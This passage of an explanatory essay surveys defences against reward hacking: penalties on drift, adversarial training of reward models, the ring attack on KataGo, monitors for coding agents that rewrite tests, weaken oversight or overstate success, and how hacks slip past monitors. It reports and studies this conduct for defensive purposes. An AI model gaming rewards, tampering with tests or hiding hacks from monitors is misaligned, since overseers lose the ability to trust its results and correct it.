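| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

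For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visited states, so the fourth row only compares KL with chi-squared, and the difference is small. The choice of penalty matters much more for glucose control. There, the action-based KL penalty did slightly worse than the trusted policy, while the chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the chi-squared penalty achieved only 11%, and a KL penalty on visited states alone did better, scoring −10.24.

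These figures are favourable because they use the best strength for each penalty, and picking it requires knowing the true reward. The chi-squared penalty is also harder to implement, because nobody can calculate the visit frequencies exactly in a large environment. The team instead trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and used its output as an estimate.

### What the limits cost

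A limit that prevents a collapse can also prevent real improvement, and which effect is larger depends on how good the proxy is. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small language models on the GSM8K word problems with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other replaced the correctness check with a score from a small language model that was easy to fool. The table shows the percentage of test problems the trained models solved.

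| Reward and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger model solved 37.5% of the problems before training, so optimizing against the judge without a penalty destroyed nearly all of its ability. The KL penalty prevented that. But when the reward was sound, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight percentage points.

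Suppose a developer has to decide whether to use a KL penalty without knowing whether the reward is more like the rule or the judge. For the larger model, the penalty lowers the score by 0.5 points if the reward is like the rule and raises it by 53.6 if it is like the judge, so the penalty is worth using if the chance of a judge-like reward is above about 1%. For the smaller model, the penalty lowers the score by 7.9 or raises it by 3.5, so the chance would have to be above 69%. The larger model's figures come from single runs, but with thresholds this far apart, it makes little sense to always use the penalty or never use it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of some recent models, including GLM-4.5, have stopped using the penalty with rule-based rewards.

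The gradient penalty in the last column favours regions where the proxy reward is flatter, without limiting how far the model can move to reach them. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked solutions tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the model's parameters loses a lot of proxy reward, and they expect the proxy to be more accurate in flatter regions. The penalty did best in all four rows. It could still fail if a proxy were wrong over a broad, flat region, though the team didn't find such a case.

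A KL penalty can preserve bad behaviour, because it pulls the model back towards whatever the starting model did. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers along with the correct ones. In one experiment, training without a penalty made the wrong answers rarer. A strong KL penalty undid this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training without the penalty would reach.

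Improving the proxy can make the penalty unnecessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give cautious scores to answers that an ordinary one might overrate. Language models did much better with a KL penalty when the reward model was ordinary, but did better without one when it was cautious. Caution can also exclude good answers. Yu and colleagues, who penalize unfamiliar answers, criticize an earlier best-of-*N* method for rejecting better answers that are only slightly unusual.

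A more selective approach penalizes specific faults. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model read output samples during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and gave better results. This approach avoids holding back improvements along with errors, but it gives up the main advantage of a general limit, because the language model can only write penalties for faults it recognizes.

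## Adversarial training against exploiters

Penalties and stopping rules restrain a system that its developers control, but not an outsider who has their own reasons to raise the score. An exploiter searches for a proxy's weak points, and when someone fixes one, looks for another. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives an example from electricity markets that set output and prices with a known optimization procedure. A company that owns power stations can predict how the procedure will respond and time its maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

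A proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will hold up against an exploiter. If a reward model overrates one answer in a hundred, someone who tries 500 varied answers at random has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one overrated answer, and can then reuse whatever made it work.

The exploiter can also be the system in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes a language model as an adaptive adversary when it trains against a reward model. The language model doesn't need to intend to cheat. Training reinforces whatever raised the score, so it works as a search for the reward model's mistakes, and this search continues if developers correct the reward model and resume training.

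Learning one exploit can make a model more prone to others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a language model to exploit the reward in coding tasks, such as by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. Its rate of sycophancy, measured as how often it abandoned correct answers when users disagreed, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although training had not rewarded this. Fixing only the coding tests might therefore leave other problems in place.

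### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimizes a proxy's average error on examples that someone has collected. Adversarial training minimizes its error on the worst examples that an attacker could produce. For a reward model, we can write this as

min_θ E_x [ max_{y ∈ A(x)} L(θ, x, y) ]

Here *θ* is the reward model's parameters, *x* is a prompt and *A*(*x*) is the set of bad answers available to the attacker. The loss *L* is the amount by which the bad answer *y* outscores a good one, or zero if the good one scores higher. For each prompt, the attacker picks the bad answer with the largest loss. E averages these losses over prompts, and the developer picks the parameters that minimize this average.

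The two objectives can favour different models. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of misleading answer, each paired with a good one. The reward model with the best average preferred the good answer 84.1% of the time, but only 60.9% of the time on its worst kind. Another averaged 82.8%, with a worst result of 65.7%. A developer who cares about the average would choose the first, but one who expects an attacker to find the weakest kind would choose the second. Each of those worst results comes from fewer than 70 test pairs, so the gap between them could be chance. Some weaknesses were too large to be chance, though. One reward model was right every time about one type of broken reasoning, but only 21% of the time when the misleading answer had dropped necessary caveats.

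Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. In practice, developers approximate it with a loop.

1. Search for answers that score high and are bad.
2. Label them as bad.
3. Retrain the reward model with these examples added.
4. Search again, this time against the retrained model.

A search can underestimate the worst-case loss but cannot overestimate it. If the worst available answer has a loss of 10 but the worst one the search finds has a loss of 3, the model is retrained on the answer with a loss of 3.

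### Reward models that train on their own mistakes

Step 2 is expensive if people have to do the labelling. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoid this by using a second reward model. They train an attacking language model to write answers that the target reward model likes and the second one dislikes. If *R*₁ is the target's score and *R*₂ is the other's, the attacker earns

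*R*₁ − *λR*₂

as long as *R*₁ is above the average score of the starting model's answers to that prompt. Otherwise it earns a much lower amount. With *λ* at 2, an answer that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the other model earns 5.5. An answer that both models like, with scores of 1.5 and 1.4, earns −1.3.

The team keeps only the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each with an ordinary answer that the target rates above average, and labels the ordinary one as better. It then adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original human comparisons, trains a new reward model from scratch, and repeats the attack.

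The labels depend on the assumption that strong disagreement means a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a simulation that treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding bad answers from the attacker, but it is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary ones.

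The attack worked on three leading reward models, with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges rated the attacker's answer worse than the ordinary one in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the highly scored answers just repeated the prompt, and others contained gibberish or had no punctuation. For one of the three reward models, an AI judge rated the attacker's answer worse only 24% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such answers may fool AI judges too. If so, automated labelling could miss them.

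Language models trained against the hardened reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. The whole process used about three times as much computing as standard training. In the simulation, language models' peak scores rose only slightly, and the main gain was that scores no longer collapsed after the peak. A developer who could tell exactly when hacking begins might get most of the benefit with less computing by stopping training at that point.

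After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. However, the training examples came from the same kind of attack, so the result doesn't show how well the reward model would resist a different kind. The search also misses any flaw that both reward models share. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final language models worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar.

Beigi and colleagues tested the problem of shared flaws directly by comparing Bukharin's method with retraining the reward model on the outputs of a "hacker", a language model that had learned to gain reward while evading a detector. The table gives failure rates in percent for one 8-billion-parameter language model.

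| Reward model used in training | Sycophancy | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary | 67.6 | 56.9 |
| Hardened by Bukharin's method | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| Retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1 | 32.3 |

Both methods undo much of the damage, but test gaming remains about nine times as common as before training. Beigi and colleagues explain that two reward models with the same training data tend to share its biases, so they don't disagree about a plausible, flattering answer. They call a retrained reward model a one-time fix that a language model can eventually get around, and they got better results by keeping a detector running throughout training. But they retrained the reward model on the hacker's outputs only once, so their comparison doesn't show how much repeated rounds would help.

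*HARVE* also reports modest gains from training on known flaws. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the eight reward models on examples from their weakest categories, mixed with ordinary comparisons, accuracy in those categories rose by about seven percentage points on average. Editing the models' final layer to ignore the features that distinguished misleading answers raised it by 21 points. The paper did not test either method against an attacker that could adapt to it.

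### Defences that don't carry over

Tamber and colleagues measured whether training against one attack protects against others. Three of their attacks edit a bad answer, up to 512 times, until it outscores a good one. The edits are simple changes to letters and words, word swaps chosen using access to the reward model's internals, or word swaps that a second language model rates as plausible. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

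Training reward models on a mixture of attack methods helped against all four. The success rate of simple edits fell from 93% to 63%, and their average number of steps rose from 98 to 276, counting each failure as 512 steps. Plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, though they took 83 steps instead of 49. Inserted sentences rarely worked before training and almost never worked after it.

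Protection transferred less well in rerankers, which are models that put search results in order. Training on simple edits slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences cut their success rate to 0.2%, but the success rate of swaps that use the model's internals rose from 97.9% to 100%.

Training with the hardened reward models also produced slightly better language models. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the language model trained with the hardened version 46.3% of the time and the other language model 42.6% of the time, and the rest were ties. The language model trained with the hardened version also drifted less from its starting point, as we would expect if it had exploited fewer of the reward model's mistakes.

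### Superhuman Go programs and their attackers

The board game Go should be an easy setting in which to defend a system, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the best programs play far better than any person. Before each move, a program searches possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, is superhuman with a few dozen to a few thousand visits, depending on the version.

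Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers by playing them against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. After the team gave KataGo a rule against early passing, that attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

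A second attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a different weakness. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker still lost to amateur players, so it had not become good at Go.

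In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started with the ring attack already under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but it recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program on a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to test whether the older type of network caused the weakness.

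The table shows how often the attackers won. All used a version of the ring attack except the one marked "gift", which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
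| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

More search usually helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. But attackers also succeeded against the May 2024 version, so search and adversarial training together were still not enough to stop them.

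Within the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained against. The next attacker moved the ring or changed the stones inside it. To people these changes are subtle and no harder to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea. A comment on *Beyond the Board* suggests that many separate flaws remain because rings are so rare in ordinary training games, and that each attacker finds only one or two of these flaws.

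These losses are very different from ordinary defeats. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes Shin as saying that people cannot beat such a program in an even game. Yet a Go expert on Wang's team, who had learned the ring attack from the attacker's games, used it to win over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

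In August 2026 the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing in a deliberately chaotic, weak-looking way (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark fits the earlier results, but it isn't a controlled test of a current, defended network.

### Egg forgery

Parasitic birds and their hosts have gone through a similar loop over many generations. Hosts that throw out foreign eggs raise more of their own young, which favours parasites whose eggs look more like the host's. In Zambia, the biologists Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens put foreign eggs into the nests of tawny-flanked prinias, which the cuckoo finch parasitizes. The more an egg differed from the prinia's own in colour and in certain features of its markings, the more likely the prinia was to reject it. Real cuckoo finch eggs differed from prinia eggs mainly in these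 same features, so selection had made the hosts sensitive to the differences that helped them detect the parasite's eggs.

Prinias also defend themselves with varied eggs. Each female's eggs look alike but differ greatly from other females' eggs, so a forgery that matches one clutch stands out in most others. Spottiswoode and Stevens compared three species and found that the one with the most varied eggs was the worst at telling eggs apart, while the one with the least varied eggs was the best. In their simulations, varied eggs and good discrimination protected the hosts about equally well.

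AI developers mostly lack this second defence because they give every user a copy of the same system, so an attack that works on one copy works on all of them. The ring attack sometimes worked even against different programs. Wang's attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against one other superhuman program and 3.5% against another.

### Making attacks expensive

The main objection to adversarial training is that it covers only the attacks the search finds. The Go results support this, since each repair held against the old attacker but failed against a new one. Adversarial training can also make the hacking harder to detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which the reward model and the language model take turns adapting to each other, without new human labels at every step. It warns that the two may settle into a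 state where the hacking continues less visibly.

One reply is that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack if it makes attacks cost more than they are worth. Suppose a seller gains £200 by getting a product to the top of a search ranking, and each attempt costs £1 and works one time in a hundred. Success then costs £100 on average, so the attack pays. If adversarial training cuts the success rate to one in three hundred, the average cost rises to £300 and the attack no longer pays. But someone who can sell the same trick to fifty sellers could still profit. The argument is therefore weaker when one discovery is easy to copy, as the ring attack was, than when every attack needs fresh effort.

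Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the compute needed to train a successful attacker, and their results on this measure are mixed. Against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, the new attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to exploit the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, however, the new attacker plateaued at a 4% win rate and was still there after about 1,400 GPU-days. The defence made attacks require more compute only when it was combined with more search, and even then the attacker from the final round succeeded with about a quarter of the compute used for the defended program.

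When the exploiter is the model being trained, the developer controls how many training steps it has to find flaws in the reward model. Suppose hacking begins after 1,000 steps with an ordinary reward model and after 2,500 with a hardened one. A 2,000-step run with the hardened model would then end before hacking begins, even though the reward model still has flaws. A more capable language model might find those flaws faster, so the 2,500-step estimate may not hold for it.

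Developers cannot control the resources outside attackers use, but they can influence how much those attackers learn. In the Go experiments, the attackers trained against frozen copies of their targets and could query them freely. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the target while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, and faster ways to generate varied attacks for training. Faster generation would help because finding new attacks in their training loop took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

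## Monitoring, hidden measures and random checks

Adversarial training is meant to remove a proxy's weak points, whereas monitoring leaves them in place and checks for signs that someone is exploiting them. A website that hosts Go games, for example, could leave KataGo unrepaired and flag players who keep winning by capturing enormous rings of stones. A monitor can examine how someone got a score, so it can catch exploits that the score doesn't reveal. For instance, the record of an AI coding agent's edits would show if it got a perfect score by rewriting the tests.

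The disadvantage is that a monitor has to catch every attempt separately. Any hack it misses works as well as before, and someone has to check the runs it flags.

### Why good monitors raise false alarms

A monitor's detection rate is the share of hacks that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags. Neither figure tells a reviewer how likely a flagged run is to be a hack, because that also depends on how common hacking is. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the share of runs that involve hacking, then

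genuine share of flags = *d* *b* / [*d* *b* + *f* (1 − *b*)]

The hacking rate *b* varies widely between AI models. The safety company Gray Swan runs a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows what would happen if a monitor with a detection rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 5% checked 10,000 runs at four of the reported rates.

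| Model and hacking rate | Hacks caught | Hacks missed | False alarms | Genuine share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | 66 | 14 | 496 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% | 336 | 74 | 480 | 41% |
| Grok 4.7, 50.9% | 4,174 | 916 | 246 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | 5,150 | 1,130 | 186 | 97% |

The monitor is the same in every row, but almost nine in ten of its flags are wrong for the model that misbehaves least. For half of those flags to be correct, the monitor's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

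A model that rarely cheats may still need monitoring. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so even a small rate adds up. An agent that met 50 a day, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating each time, would cheat at least once on about a third of days.

The rates also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026), the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 coding sessions from real use. In 1.9% of the public sessions, an agent weakened monitoring or review without permission in a way that Transluce rated severe, and in 1.8% it seriously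 overstated its success.

Transluce reduced false alarms with a second check. When its AI judge rated a case severe, another model made the best argument that nothing was wrong and then decided whether to overrule the judge. Suppose such a check dismissed 90% of false alarms and kept 90% of genuine cases. In the first row of the table, 59 genuine flags and 50 false ones would remain, so the genuine share would rise from 12% to 54%. The improvement would be smaller if both models tended to make the same mistakes.

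A second check can't catch hacks that the monitor never flagged. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of cheating it reported in a set of agent evaluations, but it warned that its tool could have missed others. Reading a random sample of unflagged runs is one way to estimate how many hacks were missed, but the sample has to be large when hacks are rare. In the first row, someone who read 500 of the 9,438 unflagged runs would have a nearly even chance of finding no hacks.

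### How much a monitor can see

The 82% and 5% in the example come from *Terminal Wrench* (2026). Bercovich, Segal and colleagues collected 331 command-line tasks that an agent can pass without doing the work, and told three leading models of early 2026 to look for ways round the checks. This produced 3,632 successful hacks. In the most common type, the agent wrote a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. GPT-5.4, one of the three models, then acted as the monitor and gave each transcript a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It also scored 2,352 honest solutions for comparison.

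Bercovich and colleagues tested the monitor on the full transcripts, on versions in which explicit mentions of hacking were rewritten, and on versions that kept only the agent's commands and their results. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a much smaller detector, with 14 million parameters, on the same collection using a laptop. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 5%.

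| What the monitor could read | GPT-5.4 | Small detector |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction to hack | 82% | not tested |
| The agent's reasoning, with mentions of hacking rewritten | 62% | 83% |
| Commands and results only | 44% | 9% |

The 82% is inflated because the monitor could read the instruction to hack. With a detection rate of 44%, only about 7% of the flags for GPT-6.2 Astra would be actual hacks. The AUC, another common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest run. It fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 between the first and last rows, while the detection rate fell by almost half. The AUC hides much of this decline because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would flag too many honest runs to be usable.

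The small detector's lead in the middle row is partly due to easier data. Belenky and colleagues removed about a third of the hacking transcripts because they still referred to the instruction to hack. GPT-5.4 caught 71% of the hacks in the cleaned test set, compared with the small detector's 83%. But the small detector depended heavily on the agent's written reasoning. Even a version that Belenky and colleagues trained from scratch on commands and results alone caught only 23%.

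The small detector's main advantage is cost. Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that checking a transcript costs a cent with GPT-5.4 and a millionth of a dollar with their detector. A million transcripts would therefore cost $10,000 with GPT-5.4 and $1 with the detector. If 2% contained hacks, the detector would flag about 66,000 transcripts, and rechecking those with GPT-5.4 would cost about $660. However, GPT-5.4 would not recheck the 17% of hacks that the detector missed.

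All the hacks in these tests came from agents that researchers had told to hack. An agent that finds a shortcut on its own may write about it less openly, or not recognise it as a shortcut, so these detection rates may not hold in ordinary use.

### Penalizing detected tampering

Developers can also use a monitor during training, by reducing the reward for runs that it flags. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Countdown-Code* with a number puzzle. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can change both files, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, and in the basic runs the team used it only for evaluation.

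Most of the eight models tested didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But developers often train a model on a stronger model's solutions first, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions in this experiment were hacks. After training on these solutions, one 7-billion-parameter model went on to hack in over 96% of its final test runs.

The team then subtracted a penalty *p* from the reward for each hack, so an honest solution earned 1, a hack earned 1 − *p* and a failure earned 0. Hacking fell below 20%, and the share of puzzles that the model solved without hacking recovered and kept rising. Training with the penalty also reduced cheating on two sets of ordinary programming problems, from 38% to 15% of apparent successes on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

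Larger penalties worked better, as we would expect from comparing the rewards. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability *s* earns *s* on average, while a detected hack earns 1 − *p*, where *p* is the penalty. With a penalty of 0.25, an honest attempt earns more than a detected hack only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, the threshold drops to 25%. If the monitor detects only a fraction *d* of hacks, a hack earns 1 − *dp* on average, so a detection rate of 44% raises that 25% threshold to 67%. Penalties therefore deter hacking least on hard tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models that don't hack on standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions.

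*Countdown-Code* avoids the detection problem because every hack changes something other than the answer, so comparing the files before and after the run catches them all. The hacks are also obvious and happen in one step. The experiment is good evidence that penalties work with a near-perfect detector, but it provides little evidence about subtler hacks in long tasks.

Removing the hacked solutions before any training worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This requires checking every solution once, but a less accurate detector might do, because losing some honest solutions does little harm. With the rates of 82% and 5%, a filter would throw out about 770 honest solutions and leave about 34 hacks. It is uncertain whether training on those 34 could still teach the model to cheat.

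### When the monitor becomes a proxy

When training rewards a model for not being flagged, the monitor's verdict becomes a proxy for honesty and can fail as other proxies do. Rogero reports that models can learn to hide what a monitor penalizes when developers make the monitor part of the training signal.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a model produces 900 conspicuous hacks, of which the monitor catches 90%, and 100 inconspicuous ones, of which it catches 10%. The monitor flags 820 of the 1,000. If training then removes each kind in proportion to how often the monitor catches it, 90 conspicuous and 90 inconspicuous hacks remain. The monitor flags 90 of those 180, so its detection rate has dropped from 82% to 50%. Hacking has fallen by 82%, but flags have fallen by 89%, so the improvement looks larger than it is.

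Six toy experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) show a more extreme result. Each had a hack with one version that the monitor could detect and another that it couldn't, and penalties failed to suppress the undetectable version. The researchers tuned the experiments until this happened, so the results show that it's possible but not how common it is.

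A partial solution is to use one monitor in training and keep another, with different weaknesses, only for measuring the result. This resembles Garrabrant's advice to select with one proxy and check with a second. Developers also have to avoid using the second monitor to guide their own choices. If a team tries 20 training recipes and keeps the one this monitor flags least, it has done best-of-20 selection against the monitor.

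Filtering a fixed set of examples carries less of this risk, because the examples can't change in response to the filter. But hacks the filter can't recognise stay in the data.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor can also examine the numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They gave it programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. An AI judge labelled the sentences in which the model hacked and those in which it declined to. The team averaged the internal numbers for each group, then subtracted the non-hacking average from the hacking average to get a direction *v* that points towards hacking.

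How far the activity *h* lies in that direction, written *v*·*h*, serves as a monitor. It also makes an intervention possible while the model is working. The team sets a limit *τ* and removes any excess:

*h* → *h* − max(0, *v*·*h* − *τ*) *v*

If the limit is 2 and the activity measures 5, the rule subtracts 3 units. If the activity measures 1, the rule changes nothing, so most ordinary reasoning stays the same.

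Without intervention, the model hacked 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the normal ones. Limits of this kind cut hacking to 3% or less without significantly affecting the model's ability. The team got the best result by using optimization to find a direction and adding it to the model's activity throughout. This cut hacking to 0% and raised the solve rate to 82%. These figures come from one model, and the team used only 24 transcripts to find the directions.

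Adding a written list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt did almost as well, cutting hacking to 2%. Prompts are much less reliable in other studies. Rogero reprints a table from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), in which a model hacked 80% of the time with or without the line "Please do not cheat". In *Countdown-Code*, instructions not to change the tests stopped the hacking, but the stricter version also stopped the model from solving any puzzles. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less effective over long tasks, which would be a reason to prefer internal limits.

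They applied these limits only after training, so the model had no chance to adapt to them. They warn against exposing safety monitors to optimization pressure.

### Measures that are hard to aim at

Another way to protect a proxy is to make it harder for an exploiter to know what will raise the score. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes four ways to do this in schools, companies and government.

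- **Diversification** adds more measures. A school that counts only reading and arithmetic gives science a weight of zero, so even a rough measure of science helps. But extra tests are no use against pupils who cheat on tests in general.
- **Secrecy** hides the measure. It works best if people understand the goal and can pursue it without knowing how anyone will measure it.
- **Post-hoc specification** fixes part of the measure after people have acted. For example, a company might list ten indicators in January and choose their weights in December, when it can give less weight to any that someone has obviously gamed.
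- **Randomization** leaves some of the weights, or the choice of what to check, to chance.

Random checks save effort but need large penalties. Suppose an employer examines 5% of expense claims and recognises 90% of the false ones it examines. A false claim then has a 4.5% chance of being caught. If the employer refuses the claims it catches and adds a fine, a false claim for £100 still pays on average unless the fine exceeds about £2,100.

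A secret measure becomes less secret over time, because people work out what counts from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore recommends secrecy for measures that change after each use, such as exam papers. The problem is worse in AI training, where a model may receive millions of rewards, each carrying information about the measure. A developer who wants to keep a measure secret therefore can't use it to calculate rewards.

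Hidden tests for AI programmers work this way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared them with an AI judge and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Khalifa and colleagues also point out that a program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones just because it contains an ordinary mistake.

A hidden trap gives clearer evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) takes 89 command-line tasks, puts a folder with the solution and the tests in the agent's working environment, and monitors whether the agent uses it. An agent that copies the solution has clearly cheated, although one that opens the folder might only be looking around. The trap measures how willing an agent is to take those shortcuts, and it can't detect any others.

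### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested randomization in AI training. When a question has no single right answer, developers often have a judge model check each response against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", recur across questions, so a model can learn to earn those points by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content.

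At each training step, the method removes a random fraction of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ *m* *w* *s* / Σ *m* *w*

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, *s* is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and *m* is 1 if the criterion stays in and 0 if it drops out. Training compares 16 responses to each question and scores them all on the same criteria, so no response scores higher because its list was easier.

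Yang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to a separate set of questions. The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training, in percent.

| Model size | Medical: none dropped | 30% | 50% | Science: none dropped | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
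| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout improved the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and made no difference in the other. However, each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Dropout also only slows the decline. On science questions, the largest model's score peaked at 67.5% without dropout and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8% and fell by 16.4. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a better model than using dropout and training past the peak. Finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per word but is needed only for occasional checks.

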